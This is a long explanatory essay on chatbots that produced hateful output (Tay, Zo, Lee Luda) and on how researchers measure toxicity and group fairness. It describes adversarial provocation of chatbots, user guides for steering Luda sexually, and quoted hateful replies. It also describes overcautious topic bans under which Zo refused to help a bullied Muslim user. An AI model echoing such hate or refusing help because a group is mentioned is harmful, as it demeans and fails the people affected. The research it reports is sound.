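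Their other proposals are more practical. Microsoft could have controlled what went into Tay and recruited volunteers who knew they were taking part in an experiment. An outside board could have reviewed the plan, as university boards do for research on people. They also praise Candid, a social network whose software learned to score the tone of users' posts but published nothing of its own. A company can study conversation at lower risk this way, but a program that never talks would not have given Microsoft the entertaining companion it wanted.

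Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues distinguish responsibility from accountability, which arguments over blame tend to confuse. They argue that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it posted, but that only Microsoft must account for it, by explaining what happened and preventing it from happening again. This seems right. The users who dictated Nazi slogans to Tay did wrong, and the people they insulted can fairly resent them. But only Microsoft could inspect Tay, repair it or switch it off, and it had chosen to release Tay on a site well known for harassment.

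### How users saw Tay

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They found two main attitudes. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive creature that Twitter had corrupted, and often concluded that it "held up a mirror" to society. Others saw a threat and compared Tay to the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy do not report how common each attitude was.

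In "Talking to Bots" (2016), Gina Neff and Peter Nagy find two common views of Tay unsatisfactory: one blames only bad users, and the other blames a machine out of control. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that people and a program produce together. They argue that users' beliefs about a bot affect what it does. Some users expected Tay to absorb opinions and so fed it opinions, while others expected a toy and tried to break it.

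The people who worked hardest to influence Tay had gone to Twitter to do so, so its output did not mirror Twitter as a whole. XiaoIce also suggests that the story of humanity corrupting an innocent program is too simple. Neff and Nagy report that XiaoIce, whose code was functionally similar, interacted well with people on Chinese networks, which they describe as less public. Much of the attraction of coaxing a slur out of Tay was that everyone on Twitter could see it under Microsoft's name, whereas in a private conversation only the user would have seen it.

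### Zo and the forbidden topics

In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, with a much more cautious design. When a message touched on politics or religion, Zo declined to continue and asked to change the subject. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that mentions of Jews, Arabs, Muslims or the Middle East triggered these refusals regardless of context.

In one of her comparisons, she told Zo that she sometimes got bullied, and it replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When she said she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion.

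The two messages make the same request, but only the second mentions a social group. Zo comforted one user and snubbed the other, which is a failure of group fairness. A toxicity classifier would probably pass both replies, since neither contains an insult. The rule also stops bigots, but they lose only a chance to cause trouble, while their targets lose the help that Zo gives to other people.

Even a ban on discussing any religion, which Microsoft might have defended as neutral, would affect minorities more. People in a minority often have to name their group to explain what happened to them, especially when the subject is discrimination, while people in a majority usually don't because listeners take their group for granted. The rule therefore prevents Zo from responding sympathetically in many of the cases where people have trouble because of their group.

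The ban also did not reliably prevent offence. In July 2017 BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Qur'an "very violent" in reply to a question about healthcare. A check on the user's words could not have caught this, because the question was not about religion. Microsoft withdrew Zo in 2019.

### Lee Luda's borrowed sentences

Lee Luda, sometimes written as Iruda, appeared on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, built the chatbot and gave it the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people talked to it in under three weeks, according to The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021), and they admired how natural it sounded.

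It sounded natural because real people had written its lines. Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Science of Love and Text At, that analysed people's conversations on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. A user of Science of Love would submit chats with a partner to find out how much affection they contained. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission later established that Scatter Lab had used these messages for Luda in two ways, as reported by Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*:

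- It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion lines from some 600,000 people.
- It put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a response database, from which Luda selected what to say.

Luda was thus a large-scale retrieval chatbot. Its training helped it judge which stored sentence suited the conversation, and each sentence came from a private message that a young woman had sent to someone else. Oh points out in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that at most one person in each conversation had agreed to share it, and the other had no way of knowing.

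Users soon posted screenshots of hateful replies. Buaeri reports in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* that Luda answered "disgusting" and "creepy" when asked about lesbians. It said Black people "look creepy" and called the subway seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting". When a user asked, "What if someone is disabled?", it replied, "They have no choice but to die".

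Scatter Lab had tried to prevent this with a list of banned words. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021) in an interview for *Lee Lu-da 2.0* that the company compiled the list during a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people. Some 820,000 people then used Luda, and they found many topics and phrasings that the list did not cover. A longer list would have had limited effect. "They have no choice but to die" contains no slur, and "creepy" is harmless in many contexts. These replies are hateful because of the questions they answer, which a filter that looks only for bad words in a reply does not check.

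### Whether users taught Luda to hate

Most of the evidence suggests that Luda's hateful language came from the stored messages, but reports disagree. Jul Parke, writing in Asia Times, attributes it to users who deliberately "trained" Luda with toxic language. A subheading in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) also describes Luda as having been "taught hate speech".

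The same Korea Herald article quotes Kim as saying that Luda "will not immediately apply the conversation with the users to its learning system", which undermines the article's subheading. Scatter Lab planned to train Luda on hostile conversations and apply the first results by the end of March 2021, but it suspended Luda on 11 January. Kim had a motive to deny that Luda was another Tay, but his account makes the company's own data the most likely cause of the offensive output, which also reflects badly on Scatter Lab.

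The commission's findings fit what Kim said. Luda chose its replies from sentences taken from the two apps, so one user's insult could reach another user only if Scatter Lab had added it to the database. Neither Jo's account of the findings nor Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* mentions any such addition. Scatter Lab did collect personal data through Luda, including that of 39,000 children, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). This leaves some room for doubt, though collecting the data does not show that Luda learned from it.

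Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, gathered screenshots of 639 conversations with Luda that users had posted on a Korean forum between 1 and 8 January 2021. Annotators labelled the subject of each conversation and judged whether the user had been testing Luda. They saw no sign of testing in 49% of the conversations. Users were trying out hate speech or sexual harassment in 8% and probing Luda's views on social issues in 11%.

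In some of the conversations about hate speech or social issues, Luda raised the controversial topic first, even though the user wasn't trying to test it. These users told the forum how astonished they were. Researchers use the term "instigator effect" for cases where the chatbot itself introduces harmful content. Cho and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and people post the screenshots they find remarkable, so the sample can't show how common such replies were in ordinary use. But even a few cases show that Luda sometimes offended without being provoked.

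Screenshots can also be misleading. Kim told Chae that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were either manipulated or partly obscured. But Scatter Lab had apologised in January for Luda's "discriminatory remarks against minorities", which it would hardly have done if it thought users had invented them.

Some of the women whose messages filled the database may have hated lesbians or Black people, and Luda may have repeated their prejudice. But Luda may also have matched messages to unrelated questions. A woman could have typed "they look creepy" about a pair of shoes, for example, and Luda could have used her sentence to answer a question about Black people. ELIZA produced insults in a similar way when its script put a user's word into an unsuitable template. Telling prejudice from bad matching would require the original conversations. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model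 to Be Discarded* reports Scatter Lab's announcement in January 2021 that it would discard the database and the model once the official investigations were over.

Users did have some influence. Oh describes guides on male-dominated forums that explained how to "train" Luda to respond to sexual commands. Luda could use details from earlier in a conversation, so a patient user could steer it towards the replies he wanted. This affected his own conversation, but there is no good evidence that it changed Luda's replies to anyone else.

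### Why Scatter Lab withdrew Luda

The sexual guides caused the first scandal, at the end of December. In a defence published on 8 January, Kim wrote that he had expected the controversy, because experience with earlier services made it obvious that people would have unacceptable conversations with Luda. Scatter Lab had relied on a word list to contain the abuse, and after Kim's statement it could not claim, as Microsoft had with Tay, that it had not foreseen the problem.

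Complaints about hate speech followed, and then people discovered that Luda sometimes gave out what looked like real names, addresses and bank details. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January. In its statement, the company mentioned the discriminatory remarks, but Oh notes that it acted only after the privacy allegations had widened the scandal.

South Koreans then argued about who was to blame, much as people had over Tay. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) quotes Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, who held Scatter Lab responsible "rather than users who exploited the AI chatbot". Namgung Hoon, the head of Kakao Games, replied in effect that Luda had done nothing wrong by reflecting young people's prejudices, and he worried that regulation would stifle a new industry. His defence may excuse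 the chatbot, but it does not excuse Scatter Lab, which selected the messages and used them as Luda's replies. The case against Scatter Lab is also stronger than the case against Microsoft, because Luda's hateful sentences were in its database before anyone used it.

### The fine and the damages

On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. It was the first time South Korea had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The penalty was roughly 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company had used.

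The commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. Scatter Lab had told users of its apps that it might use their data for "new service development". The commission held that nobody could have understood from this phrase that their private messages would end up in a chatbot. The company had also collected the data of about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, and kept information about people who had left its apps. It had published 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 22 first names still in them. The commission also found that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses, although the company had insisted in January that its database contained nothing that could identify anyone.

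About 400 users of the apps also filed a suit in January 2021, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021). On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear and meaningful consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", which needs no consent.

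The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, or about $73 to $290. Wooyoung Lee reported in July 2025 that Scatter Lab had appealed (*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal.

Both decisions concerned privacy violations that did not depend on what Luda wrote. Neither penalised Scatter Lab or compensated anyone for Luda's statements about lesbians, disabled people or Black people. The plaintiffs were people whose messages the company had taken. A disabled person who read Luda's statement that disabled people had no choice but to die had no claim in these proceedings unless Scatter Lab had also used their messages.

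### The second Luda

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in late 2022. In the interview with Chae in August 2021, during the redevelopment, Kim said the main change was that the company was training Luda to say only new sentences, whereas the first version had returned stored ones. The new version might turn a stored sentence such as "I'm still doing this" into "I'm working hard". Scatter Lab also asked Science of Love users for consent again and removed identifying details from their messages more strictly.

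This move from retrieval towards generation mainly addresses the privacy problem, because a chatbot that never repeats a stored sentence is less likely to reveal someone's address. But a generated sentence can be as hateful as a stored one, and people can no longer read all the possible replies in advance.

Scatter Lab relied on human reviewers to screen for discrimination. Three of them would check each piece of data, using guidelines that drew on government advice and AI ethics research. Kim admitted that such judgments are subjective. For example, he said, "I don't like that person" can be harmless in one conversation and discriminatory in another. In August 2022 the company published an ethics checklist it wrote with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups.

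## Measuring offensive output, from 2019

Screenshots of Tay and Luda show that both chatbots produced hateful replies, but not how often. To find out whether users have made a chatbot worse, researchers need to compare its rate of hateful replies before it learned from those users, which is rarely zero, with its rate afterward.

### Why a chatbot can be toxic before users teach it anything

The generative chatbots of 2019 to 2021, such as Facebook's BlenderBot and Microsoft's DialoGPT, learned to converse from huge collections of online comments, mainly from Reddit. Insults in those comments are one source of toxic replies, but Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) argue in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* that the data is not the only cause. A model can exaggerate a prejudice in its training text, and developers have limited control over what it generates. Developers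 usually tested a chatbot by asking people how engaging it was or by comparing its replies with human ones. A chatbot could do well on either measure while insulting people, so these tests gave developers no reason to fix the problem.

In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) add that chatbots of this kind tended to agree with people and often copied words from the message they were answering. A chatbot that has never learned from users may therefore still agree with someone who opens with an insult about old people, or repeat the insult.

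### The instigator and yea-sayer effects

The terms "instigator effect" and "yea-sayer effect" come from Dinan and colleagues. Their example of the instigator effect, in which a chatbot introduces harmful content itself, is Tay's tweet that it hated feminists, who "should all burn in hell". They quote the tweet without the message that prompted it, so it is a less certain case than they suggest. In a second example, a chatbot called Alana read out a news article announcing that Santa Claus was dead. Most adults would find that funny, but it might upset a child, so whether a reply is harmful can depend on who receives it.

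Dinan and colleagues' example of a yea-sayer, a chatbot that goes along with a user's harmful content, is Microsoft's Zo. When a user told it that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo answered "Heck women :(". They also describe a different kind of harm, the impostor effect, in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice in an emergency or on a medical question.

"I agree with you!" is friendly in most conversations but hateful after a call for violence against immigrants. A toxicity classifier that reads only the reply will give it the same score in both cases.

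### Computing a response toxicity rate

The usual measurement has five steps:

1. **Choose test messages.** They can be friendly, hostile or taken from real conversations.
2. **Collect the replies.** The tester sends each message to the chatbot and saves its answer.
3. **Score the replies.** For years the standard classifier was the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which gives any text a toxicity score between 0 and 1.
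4. **Set a threshold.** Many researchers count a reply as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, while others use 0.7.
5. **Compute the percentage.**

$$\text{response toxicity rate}=100\times\frac{\text{number of toxic replies}}{\text{number of test messages}}$$

If 15 of 180 replies reach the threshold, the rate is 8.3%. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Perspective scores do not correspond to severity, to how common toxicity is or to how far people agree about it. A score of 0.5 does not mean that half of all readers would object, or that the reply is half as bad as the worst possible one. The choice of threshold is therefore partly arbitrary, and researchers often do not report which threshold they used.

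Classifiers also make mistakes, which can change the result a great deal. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022), in *SafetyKit*, tried three tools on 500 lines from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. One was a list of banned words. Another was a safety classifier trained to recognise anything that would be "not OK" to send to a friendly stranger. The third was Perspective. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

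| | Word list | Safety classifier | Perspective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines flagged | 16 | 152 | 91 |
| Flagged lines that people also judged unsafe | 15 | 107 | 75 |
| Precision | 94% | 70% | 82% |
| Recall | 7% | 49% | 35% |
| Measured rate | 3.2% | 30.4% | 18.2% |

Precision is the share of flagged lines that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe lines that the tool flags. Human annotators had judged 217 of the 500 lines unsafe, which is 43.4%. All three tools gave a lower figure, and the word list missed almost everything. Someone who knows a tool's precision and recall can correct its estimate. For Perspective:

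$$\text{true rate}=\text{measured rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}=18.2\%\times\frac{0.8242}{0.3456}\approx 43.4\%$$

This correction works only if the tool is as accurate on the new replies as it was on the old ones, and precision changes with how common toxicity is. A classifier that understates the toxicity of a bad chatbot can therefore overstate that of a good one. Perspective wrongly flagged 16 of the 283 acceptable lines, or 5.7%. Suppose a much better chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which only 10 are toxic. At the same error rates, Perspective would catch three or four of those and wrongly flag 56 others, giving a measured rate of about 6% when the true rate is 1%.

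The real error on a good chatbot would probably be smaller, because acceptable lines from hostile conversations are unusually hard to judge. But a tester can't know this without asking people to label a sample of the replies. A rate can also be nearly right by luck, if the classifier misses about as many toxic posts as it wrongly flags. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI, compared a classifier with human labels and found that it missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 others.

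Testing the same chatbot before and after it learns from users reduces the effect of the classifier's errors, since similar errors affect both measurements. But if users have taught the chatbot to express contempt politely, the classifier may miss the change.

### Paying people to provoke chatbots

In 2019, Facebook researchers asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept as safe. Xu and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots. Their crowdworkers tried to goad a chatbot into unsafe replies during 14-turn conversations, and labeled each reply safe or unsafe as they went. Three other people then checked the labels.

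The resulting collection contained 5,784 conversations, with 78,874 lines in total. About 40% of the lines were offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. If people and chatbots wrote the same number of lines, roughly a quarter of the chatbots' lines were offensive.

This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because it depends on how skilled people are at provoking the chatbots. Crowdworkers drew out unsafe replies more often as they did more of these tasks. Within a conversation, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each additional line. The chatbots also gave more unsafe replies after Xu and colleagues told crowdworkers to ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead of swearing. A company that tests its chatbot only with a list of swear words would miss this weakness.

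To compare chatbots fairly, Xu and colleagues had each one write the next reply in 180 of the conversations and asked people to judge the replies. The larger BlenderBot gave a safe reply only 55% of the time, and GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, did so 59.4% of the time. The chatbots did not do much better on plainly toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, which were not meant to trick them. DialoGPT was the safest of the standard models on those comments, at 68.3%.

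### The SafetyKit tests

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Dinan and colleagues built SafetyKit, a set of quick automatic checks. They sent five chatbots 180 messages of each of four kinds and checked the replies with three tools. One chatbot, Kuki, mostly follows hand-written rules and has won the Loebner Prize five times. The table gives the percentage of replies that at least one tool flagged.

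| Chatbot | Friendly messages | Twitter messages | Offensive messages | Attempts to provoke |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BlenderBot, small | 1.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| BlenderBot, large | 2.8 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| DialoGPT | 8.9 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8 | 11.1 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Kuki | 6.1 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 9.4 |

DialoGPT's toxicity rate is 9% or 44% depending on the messages it receives, so a toxicity rate means very little unless the tester also reports the messages. The messages also affect how chatbots rank against each other. GPT-2 did worst with friendly messages and second best with tweets.

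Kuki uses hand-written rules, but its rate of offensive replies was still above zero. The replies that all three tools flagged often repeated some or all of the user's message, much as Microsoft's Santa returned the journalist's insult.

For four of the five chatbots, the tools flagged a smaller share of replies when people tried to provoke the chatbot than when people were openly offensive. The chatbots may have missed subtle provocations and answered blandly, but Dinan and colleagues also suspect that the tools missed subtle offence in the replies. The second explanation must account for much of the difference. The attempts to provoke came from the same 180 conversations that Xu and colleagues had used, and their human judges found 45% of the larger BlenderBot's replies unsafe. The tools combined flagged 23.3%, and Perspective by itself flagged 8.3%. Correcting Perspective's figure with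 the formula above gives about 20%, still less than half of what the judges found. The formula probably fails here because it was based on 500 lines that included people's messages, which were more openly insulting than the chatbots' replies.

Dinan and colleagues tested the yea-sayer effect separately. They combined 17 descriptions of social groups with ten negative adjectives and three wordings, such as "X are Y" and "I think X are Y", which gave 510 hateful messages. Then they tried four automatic ways to tell whether a reply agreed. The results were hard to reconcile:

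- By sentiment analysis, which looks for positive words, 76% of DialoGPT's replies agreed.
- By a classifier trained to recognise agreement, 22% did.
- By a search for replies without a negative such as "not", 4% did.
- A classifier that reads the conversation as well as the reply found 72% offensive.

Much of this confusion came from the phrase "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a stock remark on Reddit. Over half of DialoGPT's replies began with it and went on to agree. These replies are supportive, but "don't" counts as a negative.

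Three of the researchers then labelled 75 replies themselves. Their judgments matched the classifier that takes the conversation as input fairly well (rank correlation 0.61), the agreement classifier less well (0.30) and the search for negatives not at all (−0.09). They also came to doubt that agreement was the right thing to measure, because a reply such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" does not agree with a hateful message but is still a weak response to it.

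Small changes of wording also affected the replies. The larger BlenderBot answered an insult with "I know, right?" but objected mildly when the same insult was reworded. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore record agreement or disagreement more or less by chance.

### Toxic replies to harmless messages

Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, worked at a much larger scale. They took a million comments from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and another million from four Reddit forums. They sent each comment to the small BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, a larger model trained further on tweets, and scored the comments and replies with Perspective.

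About 8% of BlenderBot's replies to 4chan comments were toxic, as were about 7% of TwitterBot's. Most of BlenderBot's toxic replies followed comments that Perspective had scored as harmless, because there were more of these than toxic ones. A harmless comment was followed by a toxic reply in 5.2% of all exchanges, and both sides were toxic in 3.2%. BlenderBot was still more likely to give a toxic reply to a toxic comment (about 11%) than to a harmless one (about 7%). For TwitterBot the figures were about 15% and 4%.

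Some of the 4chan comments classed as non-toxic were probably hostile. Si and colleagues called a comment non-toxic when Perspective scored it below 0.5, but Perspective misses a lot of hostility that avoids obvious insults, and such hostility is common on that board. The Reddit results are a better guide to ordinary conversation. Between 0.5% and 1.5% of all Reddit exchanges paired a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply, and the politics forum had the highest rate for both chatbots.

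Si and colleagues also found harmless-looking messages that set off toxic replies more often. These messages drew toxic replies 23.5% of the time from TwitterBot, the chatbot the researchers had used to find them, and 8.3% of the time from DialoGPT, which wasn't part of the search. An average over ordinary messages therefore doesn't show what a determined user could get a chatbot to say.

### Whose language gets flagged

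Classifiers make more mistakes about some groups than others. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because of the word "gay". Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they list later findings of the same sort:

- It disproportionately flags African-American English.
- It also flags slurs that a group has reclaimed and uses about itself in a friendly way.
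- It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.
- It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Other tools have similar faults. Dinan and colleagues cite research in which models trained on widely used hate-speech data labelled tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other people's. SafetyKit's word list includes "twink", which gay men use about one another.

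Perspective also often misses hatred against marginalised groups when the writer relies on hints and background knowledge. The classifier can therefore flag these groups' ordinary speech while letting through some of the abuse they receive. Jigsaw published only part of its instructions for labelling Perspective's training data and never documented who did the labelling, so outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their cause.

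This makes the response toxicity rate unfair, and a developer who tries to lower it can make a chatbot worse for the people the measure is supposed to protect. Suppose a gay man writes that he feels lonely. A chatbot that replies "Plenty of gay men feel that way" may be wrongly marked as toxic, while one that changes the subject is not. Differences in how chatbots treat groups therefore need separate tests.

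### What developers tried, and how well it worked

The most obvious remedy is to remove toxic conversations from the training data. Xu and colleagues found that this must include the huge original collection of text, because a model that has learned offensive language can still use it after further training on clean examples. But a model that has never seen abuse hasn't learned how to answer it and may just copy it. Filters may also wrongly remove African-American English, as Hartmann and colleagues warn, and the chatbot then learns less of it and understands its speakers less well. Google and DeepMind both reported filtering training text with Perspective. Testing a model with the same tool can't reveal what the filter removed by mistake.

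A second remedy is a safety layer, a classifier that checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply before the reply appears. If it flags either one, the chatbot says something like "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggests a randomly chosen safe topic. Xu and colleagues trained such a classifier on their hostile conversations and added it to the larger BlenderBot. Safe replies on the provocation test rose from 55% to 94.4%, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before.

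That is a large improvement, but the classifier was trained on the same kind of conversation as the test, so it would probably do less well against new tactics. Anyone who runs an openly published model can also remove the layer. And if the classifier wrongly flags a message because it mentions a group, the chatbot changes the subject and snubs the user, as Zo did. Si and colleagues found another drawback when they tried a safety filter against their harmless-looking messages. The filter cut the messages' success rate on DialoGPT from 8.3% to 3.8%, but made the chatbots noticeably less useful.

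Xu and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to respond safely. Wherever the training data contained an offensive message or reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, so that the model learned to change the subject without a separate classifier. This raised safe replies on the provocation test to 78.3%, compared with up to 83.9% when the same classifiers were used as a safety layer.

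Even the best version gave an unsafe reply 5.6% of the time. Xu and colleagues ask whether a chatbot with that rate is good enough to release, but don't claim to know. The answer surely depends on how many people will use it and how many of them will try to provoke it.

### Testing moderation on real incidents

Crowdworkers and researchers invent most test messages, which may not resemble what goes wrong in practice. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 for which they had credible evidence and all or much of the conversation. They wrote a corrected version of each one, with an acceptable reply from the chatbot. Then they ran moderation systems on both sets to see how many incidents each would have caught, and how many acceptable conversations it would have flagged. These are some of the results:

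| System | Incidents caught, of 68 | Acceptable versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 | 0 |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, instructed to moderate | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to moderate | 61 | 5 |

Perspective's poor score is not a fair test of toxicity detection, because more than a third of the incidents involved false information, which Perspective does not try to detect. In other incidents, chatbots promised customers free products or ended a conversation too early. Some incidents, however, combined a false statement with contempt for a group. One was Tay's reply that the Holocaust "was made up", which contains no insulting word.

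General-purpose models did much better, probably because they could read the whole conversation and had a description of each type of failure. Le Jeune and colleagues gave the models the same categories they had used to sort the incidents, an advantage a company facing a new kind of failure wouldn't have. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected replies, so it may have been more likely to accept them.

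The collection is small and includes only incidents that became public. Le Jeune and colleagues also counted harm to the company running the chatbot, such as damage to its reputation, but not harm to the people it insulted. Within those limits, they blamed flaws in the model for 76% of incidents and intentional abuse for only 15%, although Tay's story has made hostile users seem the typical cause.

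### Current chatbots

Chatbots have improved a great deal since BlenderBot. The remaining rate is much harder to pin down, because researchers and companies measure different things.

For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 real conversations that users of five services had shared, most of them dating from 2023 to October 2025. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' replies, with rates ranging from 1.8% for Perplexity to 6.3% for Grok. Detoxify, an open classifier, flagged 1.6%. Their results differed most for Claude, which had the highest rate under Detoxify (6.4%) but a slightly below-average rate under OpenAI's service (3.1%). The dataset included only 946 Claude conversations, so neither figure supports a firm ranking. Yan and colleagues used a Detoxify threshold of 0.1, far stricter than the 0.5 in the older studies.

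On all five services, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies (rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.66). This fits the yea-sayer effect but doesn't establish it, because the message and the reply will both score high if a user pastes in an abusive email and asks for a summary, and a user may turn hostile because of a bad reply. The correlation also isn't evidence of lasting learning, because the hostility may affect only that conversation.

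OpenAI reports much lower figures for its own models. Using a realistic mix of conversations, it estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, would comply with its harassment policy. That is about one violation in 2,150 outputs, before any further safeguards. This estimate and the 2.9% that OpenAI's moderation service flagged for ChatGPT in *ShareChat* could both be right, because the service covers thirteen categories of content, not just harassment, and *ShareChat* includes much older models. A classifier might also flag a reply that quotes an insult to translate it, even though the reply doesn't break the policy.

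A low rate can still produce many offensive replies. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025. If each of them received one reply a week, over 300,000 replies a week would violate the harassment policy at the rate OpenAI estimated.

OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models handled them badly. In August 2026, two GPT-5.6 models scored 0.982 and 0.965 on the "hate" part of this test, where 1 means no violations. Some earlier models had scored 1.000. Differences this small could come from a handful of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests. It also warns that error rates on the difficult conversations don't represent ordinary use.

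Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the tests keep changing. OpenAI replaced its older tests because its models had nearly stopped failing them, and with GPT-5.5 Instant it merged its separate "hate" and "harassment" tests into one.

In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the model's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the move towards measuring real traffic. He doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, so long as such statements are rare in practice. This is reasonable for a private chat, where only the person who tricked the model sees the reply. It is less convincing for a chatbot that posts in public or learns from its conversations, because hateful statements can reach people who did nothing to provoke them.

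Smaller models that anyone can download still often give toxic replies to hateful prompts. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, released in 2024, with prompts from a collection of hateful statements about minorities. Between 34% and 40% of their replies were toxic. These models are well behind current ones, but companies can still build chatbots on them.

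### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not help users move to another tool. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective measurements in SafetyKit or in the study by Si and colleagues.

Perspective measurements were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the tool from time to time without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite researchers who rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version and found that the number labelled toxic had fallen by 49%. The same update changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark, although the models' outputs had not changed. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That was enough for a BlenderBot reply,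 but replies in *ShareChat* average more than 1,100 tokens, or word pieces, so most of a typical one would have gone unscored.

None of the replacements solves all these problems. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and its makers warn that it treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and similar models let testers define harmful content themselves, which helps with context, but two testers may then measure different things under the same name.

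Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective. They recommend that new studies use human labels where possible, and otherwise use open classifiers and report the exact version.

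## Measuring unequal treatment of social groups, 2020 to 2026

An overall toxicity rate averages over everyone who uses a chatbot, so it can be low even when one group gets harmful replies much more often than others. Suppose 5% of users belong to a minority and get harmful replies 3% of the time, while everyone else gets them 1% of the time. The overall rate is 1.1%, close to the majority's 1%. A tester has to measure the groups separately to notice that the minority gets harmful replies three times as often.

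### Three questions about groups

Researchers use the word "bias" for answers to three different questions, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another:

- What does the chatbot say about a group? If it agrees that old people are useless, it demeans them even when the user is young.
- How does it treat a user who seems to belong to the group? Zo, for example, snubbed a user who mentioned being Muslim.
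- How well does it work for that user? A tenant who writes in Tagalog may get a polite but wrong answer about a deposit.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person chatting. Older research mostly concerned people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

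Testers can easily confuse the user with the person being discussed. In the message "She has a cute laugh", the word "she" gives the chatbot no information about the user.

### The rate gap and the counterfactual test

The simplest measure is the difference between two groups' rates of harmful replies. If a chatbot gives $h_A$ harmful replies to $n_A$ prompts for group A, and $h_B$ to $n_B$ prompts for group B, then:

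$$\text{gap}=p_A-p_B=\frac{h_A}{n_A}-\frac{h_B}{n_B}$$

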